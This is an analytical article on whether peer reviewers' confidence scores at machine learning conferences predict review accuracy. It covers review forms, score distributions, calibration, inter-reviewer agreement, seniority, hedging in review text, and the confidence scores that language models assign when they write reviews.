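# Do reviewers' confidence scores track the accuracy of reviews at machine learning conferences?

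## What the confidence score asks, and what accuracy can mean

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where other fields would use journals. Three of the most prominent are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Each receives thousands of papers a year and accepts a minority of them. Volunteer reviewers read each paper, write comments and give it an overall score, called the rating. On most review forms they also enter a confidence score, usually a whole number from 1 to 5, to indicate how sure they are of their assessment.

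An area chair, the senior committee member who reads a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection, can use the confidence score to decide how much weight to give each review. If two reviewers want to accept a paper and a third wants to reject it, it seems to matter whether the third is a specialist who went through the proofs or a newcomer who guessed. But a high score is informative only if confident reviewers are more accurate, and conference organisers disagree on how far to trust it. CoRL, a robotics conference, tells reviewers in its *instruction for reviewers* to set the score honestly so that the area chair knows how to weigh the review. NeurIPS (2026) gives area chairs nearly the opposite advice in its handbook: judge the quality of the review and pay less attention to the confidence score, which "may be more a measure of personality".

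### How a paper gets reviewed

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 described their review process in unusual detail. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%). More than 8,000 reviewers took part, along with 708 area chairs, 95 senior area chairs who each oversaw a few area chairs, and four program chairs. Reviewers and authors did not know each other's identities.

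Each reviewer first writes a review alone and records a first-round rating and a confidence score. At NeurIPS 2021, 99.7% of papers had at least three reviews when the organisers released the reviews to authors, who then had a week to reply. After that, the reviewers, who could now read one another's reviews, discussed the paper and could change their ratings. The final rating was the one in place when the discussion ended. The area chair wrote a meta-review explaining a recommendation, and senior area chairs and program chairs helped settle borderline cases. The process took four months from submission to decision.

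The other conferences follow the same outline with some differences. ICLR conducts much of the process in public. For its 2027 meeting, it posted the reviews on 29 October 2026 and let anyone with an account comment until 11 November. It then closed the discussion to everyone but reviewers and area chairs, with decisions due on 9 December. In 2026 ICLR also encouraged area chairs to hold a video meeting with the reviewers of borderline papers. ICML in 2026 limited the exchange between authors and reviewers to three rounds of 5,000 characters each, and had reviewers write a final justification saying whether the reply had changed their minds. NeurIPS now has area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors reply, so that authors know which points could change the outcome.

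Anyone studying confidence scores from public data faces two problems. The first is that all three conferences use OpenReview, which overwrites a first-round rating when the reviewer changes it, as Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) note in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs*. Unless someone saved the earlier ratings, only the final ones survive, and by then the reviewers have influenced each other. The effect may be modest, since they cite an analysis of ICLR in which 75 to 81% of reviews did not change. The second problem is that most reviews of rejected papers are missing for NeurIPS and ICML. ICLR keeps these reviews public, but the other two conferences don't release them unless the authors opt in, and few do. The NeurIPS 2025 collection that Sharma and colleagues assembled has 5,275 accepted papers and 251 rejected ones.

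### Five levels, several claims

The NeurIPS 2021 form, which Beygelzimer and colleagues reprint, defines each confidence level in two or three sentences. The table below sorts the clauses by subject. A dash means the level has no clause on that subject.

| Level | Certainty | Understanding of the paper | Knowledge of related work | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Absolutely certain | – | Very familiar | Checked the mathematics and other details carefully |
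| 4 | Confident, short of certain | Unlikely to have missed parts | Unlikely to have gaps | – |
| 3 | Fairly confident | May have missed some parts | May have gaps | No careful check |
| 2 | Willing to defend the assessment | Quite likely missed central parts | Quite likely to have gaps | No careful check |
| 1 | Educated guess | Found the paper hard to follow, or works in another area | Works in another area | No careful check |

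The confidence scale combines a reviewer's certainty, understanding of the paper, knowledge of related work, and checking of the details into one score, though these need not rise and fall together. A mathematician from a neighbouring field may verify every line of a proof without knowing whether somebody published the same theorem last year, and no level describes that reviewer. A leading specialist may read a paper quickly without checking the proofs. Level 5 would be false for the specialist because it includes careful checking, and level 3 would understate what they know. That leaves level 4, the most common answer, which doesn't mention checking and so can come from reviewers who checked the details as well as those who didn't.

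The middle levels also join their clauses with "or", so a reviewer who picks 3 may have failed to follow the argument or may just not have read some related papers. An area chair cannot tell which from the number.

The confidence score applies to the whole assessment, which mixes questions of fact, such as whether a proof holds, with questions of judgement, such as whether anyone will care about the result. A reviewer who is sure about the proof but quite unsure about its importance still has only one number to enter. High confidence also doesn't imply a strong opinion, since a reviewer can be certain that a paper is borderline.

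At NeurIPS 2021, area chairs answered a separate certainty question that defined more clearly what they were rating. They could say that they were absolutely certain, that the decision could move up a grade, that it could move down a grade, or that they wanted to discuss it with the senior area chair. An answer like "accept, but could move down" shows which other decision the chair would tolerate, while a reviewer's confidence score of 3 or 4 does not.

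### Changes to the question

A confidence score of 5 has not meant the same thing every year. Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025) quote a shorter wording of the scale in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content*, which studies a collection drawn largely from ICLR between 2017 and 2022. Levels 3 and 4 express only degrees of certainty. Level 2 adds that the reviewer quite likely missed central parts, and level 5 adds familiarity with the literature. No level mentions checking the mathematics. But a reviewer who chooses level 5 claims to be certain that the evaluation "is correct", which is arguably bolder than claiming to be certain about one's assessment.

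Wu, Xi and Zhang reproduce one ICLR review with a confidence score of 5 and a rating of 6, just above the acceptance threshold, in which the reviewer asks how the proposed method differs from earlier ones and whether its running time grows exponentially. They present it as an example of high confidence alongside expressed doubt. That reading is fair, though the reviewer could also have been sure that the paper deserved a marginal rating as it stood and still have wanted answers.

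ICLR 2020 asked reviewers to describe their experience instead of giving a confidence score. Rieck's *A short analysis of ICLR 2020 reviews* lists the four options: not knowing much about the area, having read many papers in it, having published one or two, and having published in it for several years. Experience is easier to verify than confidence, although Rieck notes that reviewers still judge their own competence. The two also measure different things, since an experienced reviewer can be unsure about an unusual paper. Studies that pool several years of ICLR data therefore have to leave 2020 out or treat it separately.

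ICML has changed its approach to confidence more often. In 2020 it asked about expertise and confidence in two separate questions with four options each, so a reviewer could report having published in the paper's narrow area and also having probably missed some details. The top confidence option still combined careful reading with familiarity with related work. The 2022 *Review Form* had no confidence score, and reviewers stated in words how much of the paper they had read. The 2025 form had no confidence score either. Reviewers named the proofs and experiments they had checked, said which parts of the supplementary material they had looked at, and described, in an answer hidden from the authors, how well they knew the literature. These answers are probably more informative to an area chair than a number, but they are much harder to average or to correlate with anything. The ICML 2025 data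 that Sharma and colleagues tabulate contain a rating but no confidence field.

In 2026 ICML brought back the five levels, using the NeurIPS wording. The 2026 NeurIPS levels match those of 2021 almost word for word. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide describes the steps of reviewing but doesn't include the confidence question, though ICLR's 2025 reviews include confidence scores from 1 to 5.

### How reviewers use the scale

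Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, count the confidence scores at ICLR and NeurIPS year by year. At ICLR 2025, 149 reviews had a confidence score of 1, 2,787 had a 2, 13,842 a 3, 20,181 a 4 and 5,612 a 5. About 61% of reviewers' answers were therefore a 4 or a 5, and 7% were a 1 or a 2. Converting their counts for selected years to percentages gives this:

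| Conference | Reviews | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017 | 1,498 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 53.7 | 16.6 |
| ICLR 2021 | 11,508 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 28.9 | 48.8 | 15.9 |
| ICLR 2024 | 22,245 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 34.3 | 46.0 | 11.4 |
| ICLR 2025 | 42,571 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 32.5 | 47.4 | 13.2 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 10,729 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 11.1 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 16,635 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 32.4 | 45.9 | 12.5 |

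The distribution of confidence scores is much the same everywhere, even though the NeurIPS counts come mostly from accepted papers. In practice, reviewers use about three levels of the scale. At ICLR 2025, four in five reviews had a confidence score of 3 or 4, and the mean was 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Comparing confident with unconfident reviewers therefore mainly means comparing 4s and 5s with 3s, and any claim about level 1 rests on very few reviews.

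The share of 4s and 5s among ICLR confidence scores fell from 70% in 2017 to 57% in 2024, then recovered a little. Over the same years, the conference grew enormously and had to recruit far more reviewers. That could explain the fall, but so could a change in the scale's wording or in reviewers' habits, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Calibration without any rain

Weather forecasting shows what it means to trust someone's stated confidence. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and their other forecasts match in the same way. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A useful forecaster also has to give higher probabilities before wet days than before dry ones.

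A reviewer's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often, or how nearly, the reviewer is right. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 ran a similar test on authors by asking them for the probability that the conference would accept their papers. The median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted about a quarter of papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that authors overestimated their chances by roughly a factor of three. This comparison was possible because authors gave probabilities and every paper received a decision.

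Reviewers' confidence levels are not probabilities. The review form doesn't specify what share of level-4 assessments should be right, so a reviewer who is right 60% of the time at level 4 is neither overconfident nor underconfident by the form's definitions. Nobody observes a paper's true quality either, and it is doubtful that a single such quantity exists. When co-authors at NeurIPS 2021 ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time, though few people know those papers better. Beygelzimer and colleagues take this as a sign that measuring merit objectively may be impossible.

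What remains is a more modest test. One picks an outside standard, calls a review accurate to the extent that it comes close to that standard, and looks at whether level-5 reviews come closer than level-3 reviews do. The answer holds for that standard only, which is why the word "accuracy" needs a standard beside it each time. The candidates all have gaps:

- The other reviewers of the same paper are always at hand, but people with the same training can make the same mistake and agree on it.
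- A second committee that does not know of the first shows whether a decision would repeat. A prejudice common to the whole field would repeat too.
- Later citations depend on the topic, the fame of the authors and the publicity that comes with acceptance, and a flawed paper can collect plenty of them.
- Experts who review a paper again with more time have tastes of their own, and can only get through a small number of papers.
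- Whether a reviewer caught a known error is a good test of attention to correctness. It has no bearing on whether the paper was important, and errors that nobody has found yet do not enter the count.
- Reproducibility, meaning that somebody else gets the same result on trying again, is compatible with the result being trivial. Many theoretical papers have no experiment to repeat.

(Conference organisers also use "calibration" for something unrelated, the correction for reviewers or area chairs who use the rating scale more harshly or more generously than others. That is rating-scale calibration. A very harsh reviewer can be an excellent judge of their own reliability.)

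### Agreement and review noise

Comparing reviewers with each other is the cheapest of these tests and needs a measure. Think of a rating as the conference average, plus the amount by which this paper tends to score above or below it, plus the amount by which this reviewer departs from the paper's usual score. Let B be the variance between papers, and W the variance among the reviews of one paper. Two reviewers who work independently have only the paper in common, so the covariance of their ratings is B, while each rating on its own has variance B + W. Their correlation, the agreement, is

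r = B / (B + W).

An r of 1 means that reviewers of the same paper always give the same rating, and an r of 0 means that knowing one rating is no help in guessing the next. Since 1 − r equals W / (B + W), dividing by r leaves the variance among one paper's reviews relative to the variance between papers:

review noise = W / B = (1 − r) / r.

Both quantities are ratios, which helps when one conference rates papers from 1 to 10 and another from 1 to 6.

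Here is an example with invented numbers. Half the papers at a conference would average 4 if very many people reviewed them, and the other half would average 6. Every paper is one point from the overall mean of 5, so B = 1. Confident reviewers score a paper one point above or below its average with equal chance, so for them W = 1, r = 1/2 and review noise is 1. Unconfident reviewers score it two points above or below with equal chance, so for them W = 4, r = 1/5 and review noise is 4. Confident reviewers give a weaker paper 3 or 5 and a stronger paper 5 or 7, so the two may tie but the weaker paper never scores higher. Unconfident reviewers give the weaker paper 2 or 6 and the stronger one 4 or 8, so the weaker paper scores higher a quarter of the time.

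Averaging over n independent reviewers reduces W to W/n. The average of four unconfident reviewers has a noise of 4/4 = 1, the same as one confident reviewer. If real confidence scores tracked W this closely, the case for using them would be strong.

The measure has three weaknesses. W does not separate carelessness from honest differences of taste. B depends on which papers are in the data. If the public record of the invented conference held only the papers that average 6, B and r would both be 0, even with the same reviewers doing the same work. Agreement figures from NeurIPS, where most public reviews belong to accepted papers, are therefore not comparable with figures from ICLR. Finally, an error that all reviewers share counts towards B. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment, and if every reviewer took two points off papers on those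 subjects, agreement could go up.

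## What makes a reviewer report high or low confidence

Two reviewers of the same paper can report different confidence because one understands it better. They can also differ because one is a professor and the other a student, because one dislikes the paper, or because one had a language model write the review. The more these other influences affect the score, the less an area chair can learn from it about the review's accuracy, even if every reviewer answers honestly. Most of the studies below measure the confidence score without comparing it with an outside standard of the paper's merit, so they provide only indirect evidence about accuracy.

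### Seniority

The most detailed evidence on seniority comes from the 2016 NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) analysed 13,674 reviews of 2,425 papers. The organisers invited one pool of reviewers, experienced researchers nominated by area chairs, and drew a second from authors who volunteered. Senior researchers made up 60% of the invited pool and 12% of the volunteers, while PhD students made up 12% of the invited pool and 70% of the volunteers.

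That year's confidence scale had three levels. A 1 meant that the reviewer might not have understood significant parts of the paper, a 2 that they had read and understood it reasonably well, and a 3 that they were an expert who had read it in detail. Confidence rose with seniority. Shah and colleagues express the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

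| Comparison | Gap in confidence (d) |
|---|---|
| Senior researchers over PhD students | 0.36 |
| Senior over junior researchers, such as postdocs | 0.16 |
| Junior researchers over PhD students | 0.18 |
| Invited over volunteer reviewers | 0.29 |

These gaps are modest. If confidence followed a bell curve, a d of 0.36 would mean that a randomly chosen senior reviewer is more confident than a randomly chosen student about 60% of the time.

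The two pools of reviewers gave nearly the same ratings. Reviewers scored each paper separately for quality, novelty, impact and clarity, and the largest difference was in clarity (d = 0.08). Shah and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of students and those of senior researchers, although students have a reputation for harshness.

They also checked whether reviewers in one pool disagreed with each other more than those in the other. They took pairs of reviewers from the same pool who had both reviewed the same two papers, and counted how often the two put the papers in opposite orders. The pools did not differ significantly. But two volunteers seldom reviewed the same two papers, so there were only 37 to 49 volunteer comparisons for each of the four scores, and the margin of error on the difference is around 15 percentage points either way. Volunteers could have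 been a good deal noisier than invited reviewers without the test detecting it.

But if the two pools really were equally noisy, some of the differences in confidence between reviewers don't reflect differences in the quality of their ratings. A student might report a confidence of 2 where a professor would report a 3, even though their ratings are about equally dependable. An area chair who discounted the less confident review would then give senior people more influence without making decisions more accurate. Confidence scores already mattered in 2016, when the organisers sent area chairs reports flagging papers whose reviews had too little confidence, and many area chairs then recruited extra reviewers.

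This comparison has two limits. First, area chairs picked one senior expert by hand for each paper, while an algorithm assigned most of the other reviewers. Senior reviewers may therefore have been more confident partly because the papers they reviewed were closer to their own work, which is a good reason for confidence. Second, a comparison between groups doesn't show how one person uses the scale. A student who reports a confidence of 3 on one paper and 1 on another may well be more accurate on the first, even if students as a group rate their confidence too low. Testing that would require comparing each reviewer's confidence with the same reviewer's usual level.

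### The text of the review

If reviewers picked their confidence scores at random, the scores would be unrelated to what they wrote. Wu, Xi and Zhang tested for a relation in 33,952 reviews, 97% of them from ICLR and the rest from four language-processing venues. They looked at each review's length, its hedging, and the aspects of the paper that the reviewer discussed.

Hedging means wording that softens a claim, such as "seems" or "I may have missed". To find it, the researchers trained a classifier on about 58,000 peer-review sentences that had been hand-labelled in earlier research. About a quarter were labelled as hedged. The classifier was right on 88% of the test sentences, compared with 74% for calling every sentence unhedged. The researchers then discarded any sentence that didn't contain a word from a list of 378 hedge words. A second program labelled the remaining sentences by aspect,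 such as clarity, soundness or comparison with earlier work, and by whether the comment was positive or negative.

The table gives the average number of hedge sentences and the average number of total sentences for each confidence level. The hedged share is the first divided by the second, and it is rough because both averages are whole numbers.

| Confidence | Words | Sentences | Hedge sentences | Hedged share | Negative share of comments in hedge sentences |
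|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 61% |
| 2 | 354 | 18 | 3 | 17% | 64% |
| 3 | 435 | 22 | 3 | 14% | 65% |
| 4 | 492 | 25 | 4 | 16% | 67% |
| 5 | 511 | 27 | 5 | 19% | 71% |

Review length is the feature most clearly related to confidence. Reviews at confidence level 5 are more than twice as long as those at level 1, though most of the increase comes before level 4. Nearly all reviews are at levels 3 to 5, and the difference in length between those two levels is 76 words.

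The hedged share of review text does not fall as confidence rises, as it should if confident reviewers wrote more assertively. The choice of hedge words barely changes either. "Would" accounts for 15 or 16% of the most common ones at every level, though "seems" drops from 11% at level 1 to 6% at level 5, and "understand" makes the top ten only at level 1. Wu, Xi and Zhang suggest that confident reviewers hedge more often because they write more, and because experts see more limitations. They may be right, but if both fewer and more hedges would count as consistent with high confidence, the hedging results give little support to their conclusion that text and score are highly consistent.

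The correlations between confidence and the aspects reviewers comment on are more informative, though small. The strongest is 0.13, for comments comparing the paper with earlier work, and it accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The correlation is 0.09 for comments on how substantial the experiments are, and about 0.06 each for originality and soundness. These correlations may partly reflect length, since a longer review has room for more comments of every kind. The correlation for clarity is −0.06, so less confident reviewers comment on it slightly more often even though they write less. They may have found the paper hard to follow.

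These patterns suggest that reviewers report their confidence sincerely. Those who compare the paper with the literature report more confidence, those who complain that they couldn't follow it report less, and the scale's wording covers both. Wu, Xi and Zhang go further and call the scores reliable, but that doesn't follow. For example, a reviewer who misreads the central theorem and feels sure of having refuted it might explain the refutation at length and report a confidence of 5. The text and the score would match because the same mistaken belief produced both.

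The same problem limits attempts to predict confidence from the text. *How Confident Was Your Reviewer?* (Bharti, 2022) compared five methods, from linear regression to neural networks built on the language model BERT, and a BERT-based network did best. It aimed to help area chairs when a review reads as more or less certain than its score. But the model is trained on the scores that reviewers gave themselves, so a perfect model would reproduce their overconfidence. When the prediction and the score disagree, there is no way to know which is closer to the reviewer's accuracy. The narrow range of scores also makes prediction look easier than it is. Always predicting 4 would have been exactly right for 47% of the reviews at ICLR 2025, and within one level for 93%.

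### The rating itself

More confident reviewers tend to give slightly lower ratings. In *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of −0.115 between confidence and rating across 14,359 reviews from ICLR 2023. Given the spread of both scores that year, ratings fell by about a quarter of a point, on a scale from 1 to 10, for each additional level of confidence. The average half-point difference between reviewers at levels 3 and 5 could matter for a borderline paper, but confidence explains only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

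Confident reviewers also tend to give more extreme ratings. In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal examined 4,332 reviews of 1,419 papers from ICLR 2019 and measured how far each rating was from 5, which they took as the midpoint. The correlation between this distance and confidence was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). Their midpoint is slightly off, since the middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5. A 7 therefore counts as two points from the middle and a 4 as only one, though both are equally far from 5.5.

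The two results may partly reflect the same pattern. A 2 and an 8 are equally far from the midpoint, so the correlation of 0.15 could arise because confident reviewers give more extreme ratings in both directions, or mostly because they give more very low ratings. Separate figures for ratings above and below the midpoint would show which explanation is right.

Some link between confidence and extremity should appear even if reviewers are sensible and honest. A reviewer who isn't sure what to make of a paper does well to stay near the average. As before, B is the variance between papers, and V is the variance of the error in a reviewer's impression of a paper. If merit and error both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the paper's merit is

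average + B / (B + V) × (impression − average).

Suppose the average at a conference is 5 and B = 1, and a paper strikes two reviewers as a 7. One knows the field, with V = 1, and should give the paper 5 + 1/2 × 2 = 6. The other doesn't, with V = 4, and should give it 5 + 1/5 × 2 = 5.4. Well-informed reviewers therefore end up with more spread-out ratings, but so do reviewers who wrongly believe they are well informed, because reviewers act on their own guesses at V. Sun and Kejriwal's result fits good calibration and overconfidence equally well.

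This reasoning doesn't explain why confident ratings are lower, since cautious reviewers would move both high and low ratings towards the average. Several explanations are possible.

One possible reason that reviewers are more confident in negative reviews is that flaws are easier to be sure of than merits. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, but a reviewer has to check every step to be sure the proof is right. Similarly, a reviewer who remembers an earlier paper with the same result knows that the new one isn't original, but a reviewer who remembers none may not have read enough. The text analysis gives this explanation some support. Comparison with earlier work is the aspect most closely tied to confidence, and the negative share of comments rises from 61% to 71% across the confidence scale. But that rise could also occur if harsher reviewers tend to report higher confidence. A better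 test would use the NIPS 2016 form, which let reviewers flag a "fatal flaw". At least one reviewer did so for 32% of papers. If this explanation is right, the gap in confidence should be concentrated in the flagged reviews.

The NIPS 2016 data suggest that experts don't have much higher standards than other reviewers, at least if seniority is a fair measure of expertise. Senior reviewers were more confident than students but rated papers at most 0.06 standard deviations lower. Differences that small would create a correlation between confidence and rating of less than 0.01 in size, much smaller than 0.115. Seniority doesn't measure expertise in a paper's exact topic, which could still make reviewers stricter.

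Unsure reviewers may also give authors the benefit of the doubt. Rejecting a paper they haven't understood feels unfair, and a rating just above the threshold leaves the decision to others. Wu, Xi and Zhang favour a similar explanation, describing less confident reviewers as more conservative in their scoring. If this explanation is right, the low-confidence ratings are too high and the confident ones may be about right.

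Zahorodnii and colleagues interpret their result to mean that better papers get less confident reviews. Ambitious papers could well be harder to assess. But their analysis pairs each confidence score with the same reviewer's rating, so it can't distinguish whether a paper deserved a high rating or the reviewer tends to give high ratings. Comparing reviewers of the same paper would help. If the more confident of two reviewers still tends to give the lower rating, the paper's quality can't be the reason.

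Reviewers who want a paper rejected may also overstate their confidence to make rejection more likely, which would produce the same correlation.

The first of these explanations seems the most plausible, though several probably contribute. A confident rejection deserves more trust than a confident acceptance if flaws are easier to be sure of, but less if reviewers are overstating their confidence.

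### Help from language models

Reviewers began to use ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much, using reviews from ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023, CoRL 2023 and EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference. Detecting AI in a single review is error-prone, so they estimated the share for a whole group of reviews at once. Let P be the distribution of sentences that human reviewers write, and Q the distribution of sentences that the model produces from the same review instructions. If a fraction α of the sentences comes from the model, the whole collection follows

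(1 − α) P + α Q.

They estimated P from reviews known to be written by humans and Q from reviews they generated, looking only at which adjectives appear ("commendable" and "meticulous" had become much more common). They then chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable. Their estimates of α ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference.

Because the method works on groups of reviews, Liang and colleagues could apply it to each confidence level separately. The share of AI-written text was higher in reviews with low confidence, reviews that arrived within three days of the deadline, reviews that cited no literature, and reviews by people who never answered the authors' replies. This suggests that reviewers who were short of time or outside their field used AI to help with the writing and admitted in the confidence score that they weren't sure. It also suggests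 that they still chose the score themselves, because language models hardly ever give a low one, as the experiments below show.

By 2026 AI assistance was much more common, though estimates vary widely. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports how two detectors classify the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. One, from Pangram Labs, classes 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, 32% as human reviews refined by AI, and 44% as human. The other puts these shares at 5%, 61% and 34%. Nobody knows the true figures, but both detectors find AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

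The effect of language models on reviewers' confidence is less clear. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared reviews from before and after language models arrived. They found that reviews with a confidence of 1 had been getting longer since 2023, while ICLR reviews at other levels had been getting shorter. Sentence structure also became more alike across confidence levels. The increase in length at level 1 is tentative, since ICLR 2024 and 2025 had only 262 such reviews combined, but it is consistent with unsure reviewers turning to AI for help. Length may therefore now be a less reliable sign of how well a reviewer knew the paper.

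They also identified 15,659 reviews that were probably written with AI assistance and correlated the aspects mentioned with confidence. No correlation was larger than 0.04. The correlation they compared with earlier work was 0.03 at ICLR and 0.02 at NeurIPS, against 0.13 in the older data. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the older study counted aspects only in hedge sentences and the newer one counted them throughout the review. If the drop is real, the text of an AI-assisted review no longer gives much evidence that its confidence score is sincere.

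One result in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) concerns ratings, so it bears on confidence only indirectly. It covers 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human-written and one AI-written review. When one accepted and one rejected paper were compared at random, the accepted paper had the higher average rating 82% of the time in human reviews and 71% in AI reviews, counting ties as half. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. Area chairs read these reviews before deciding, so the figures partly reflect which reviews influenced them. Still, AI-written reviews seem to carry less information about the decision, and their confidence scores would need to be lower to reflect that.

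### When the model fills in the number

A reviewer who asks a language model for a complete review also gets a confidence score. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models write 11,000 reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. One of the models, OpenReviewer, had been trained specifically on human reviews. They ran each model with two prompts, a shorter "guidelines" prompt and a longer "extended" one. The table shows the percentage of reviews at each confidence level.

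| Reviewer | Prompt | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 8.8 | 33.2 | 46.0 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | extended | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | guidelines | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 | extended | 0.0 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 | guidelines | 0.0 | 3.1 | 96.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | extended | 0.0 | 3.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | guidelines | 0.0 | 27.2 | 72.8 | 0.0 |
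| OpenReviewer | extended | 0.0 | 0.1 | 77.0 | 22.9 |
| OpenReviewer | guidelines | 0.2 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | extended | 0.1 | 3.5 | 61.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | guidelines | 0.1 | 0.2 | 22.2 | 77.4 |

Levels 1 and 2 have almost disappeared. DeepSeek answers 4 almost regardless of the paper. The shorter prompt moves about a quarter of GPT-5's scores down from 4 to 3, but more than doubles Qwen's share of 5s. The papers were the same each time, so these shifts come from the wording of the prompt, not from how hard the papers were to judge.

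In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found much the same with 12 models and 898 papers. Most of the models reported confidence 0.3 to 0.8 above the human average for the same paper, and two Qwen models exceeded that average by more than a full level at one or both of the ICLR meetings tested. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than humans did. Li and colleagues note that even models with such conservative ratings can report more confidence than human reviewers, so the high confidence doesn't come from a general habit of giving high numbers.

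Żurawicki and colleagues call the gap overconfidence and say GPT-5's answers to the shorter prompt are arguably better calibrated, because they are closer to the human ones. But matching human confidence is good calibration only if the humans are well calibrated and the model is about as accurate as they are.

They also measured how well a panel's ratings agree using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Human reviewers at ICLR scored 0.34. Adding GPT-5 to the panel, with the extended prompt, gave 0.36, and adding DeepSeek gave 0.14. With that prompt, both models reported a confidence of 4 for at least 96% of papers, so an area chair would nearly always have seen the same confidence score from both, although GPT-5 agreed with the panel as well as a human reviewer did and DeepSeek hardly agreed with it.

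## Do confident reviewers agree more with each other?

Confident reviewers agree more with each other, but the difference is smaller than the best-known figures suggest, and it arises in an unexpected way. The evidence on agreement is more direct than the evidence on any other standard of accuracy, because ICLR publishes a rating and a confidence score for nearly every review.

Zahorodnii and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers of 3,798 ICLR 2023 papers. The correlation (r) between two ratings of the same paper was 0.36 overall, 0.24 at confidence level 2 and 0.49 at level 5. Review noise, calculated as (1 − r)/r, therefore falls from 3.2 at level 2 to 1.0 at level 5, so one review at level 5 would be about as informative as the average of three at level 2.

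Only 10% of reviewers chose level 5, so the 0.49 correlation is based on few pairs. ICLR 2023 had about 20,000 pairs of reviewers who shared a paper. If reviewers chose their levels independently, both chose level 5 in about 1% of those pairs, or about 200. With that many pairs, the correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.1. The margin is probably wider at level 2, which even fewer reviewers chose in neighbouring years.

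### First-round or final ratings?

Zahorodnii and colleagues don't state whether they used first-round or final ratings. The difference matters because reviewers give their final ratings after reading each other's reviews.

Zahorodnii and colleagues had 3,798 papers, close to the number left after most withdrawals, which suggests that the ratings were final. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used three dated copies of the ICLR 2023 website, which listed 4,874 papers. Authors had withdrawn 2 of them by 5 November 2022, just after the reviews came out, 698 by 20 November, and 1,020 by 10 February 2023, which left 3,854. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) has 3,812 papers for that year, excluding withdrawn papers and those rejected without review. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, analysed a collection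 of 4,919 papers that includes withdrawn ones.

A set of about 3,800 papers was therefore probably collected after the decisions, when OpenReview had overwritten the first-round ratings. For the same reason, *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) needed copies of the ICLR 2022 website made before and after the authors' replies to get both sets of ratings.

The correlation of 0.36 that Zahorodnii and colleagues found is also about the size expected from final ratings. For ICLR 2023 papers that authors did not withdraw, the variances that Arbuzov and colleagues report imply an agreement of 0.24 in the first round and 0.38 at the end. Arbuzov and colleagues noticed that 0.36 was well above their own first-round result and did not explain the difference, but final ratings would account for nearly all of it.

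### How discussion raises agreement

Final ratings are not a fair substitute for independent ones, even though most reviewers never change their ratings. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, saved the ICLR 2024 and 2025 ratings when the reviews came out and again after the authors' replies.

Arbuzov and colleagues reanalysed that archive, excluding withdrawn papers. Agreement rose from 0.17 in the first round to a final 0.33 in 2024, and from 0.15 to 0.33 in 2025. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found nearly the same final agreement, 0.327, for 8,655 ICLR 2025 papers.

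Changing a minority of ratings can double agreement because nearly all the changes are increases. Reviewers raised 30% of the 2025 ratings and lowered only 1.5%. They raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other ratings, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above it. Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much the low ratings mattered by using final values only for ratings at least 1.5 points below the others, about 18% of reviews, and initial values for the rest. This alone brought agreement in 2025 to 0.29.

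Reviewers of the same paper ended up giving only slightly closer ratings. The variance among one paper's reviews fell from 2.12 to 1.81, while the variance between papers rose from 0.37 to 0.90. Most of the increase in agreement came from papers that ICLR went on to accept, whose ratings moved further above those of other papers. The records don't show whether the higher ratings led to these acceptances or whether reviewers raised their ratings once acceptance looked likely.

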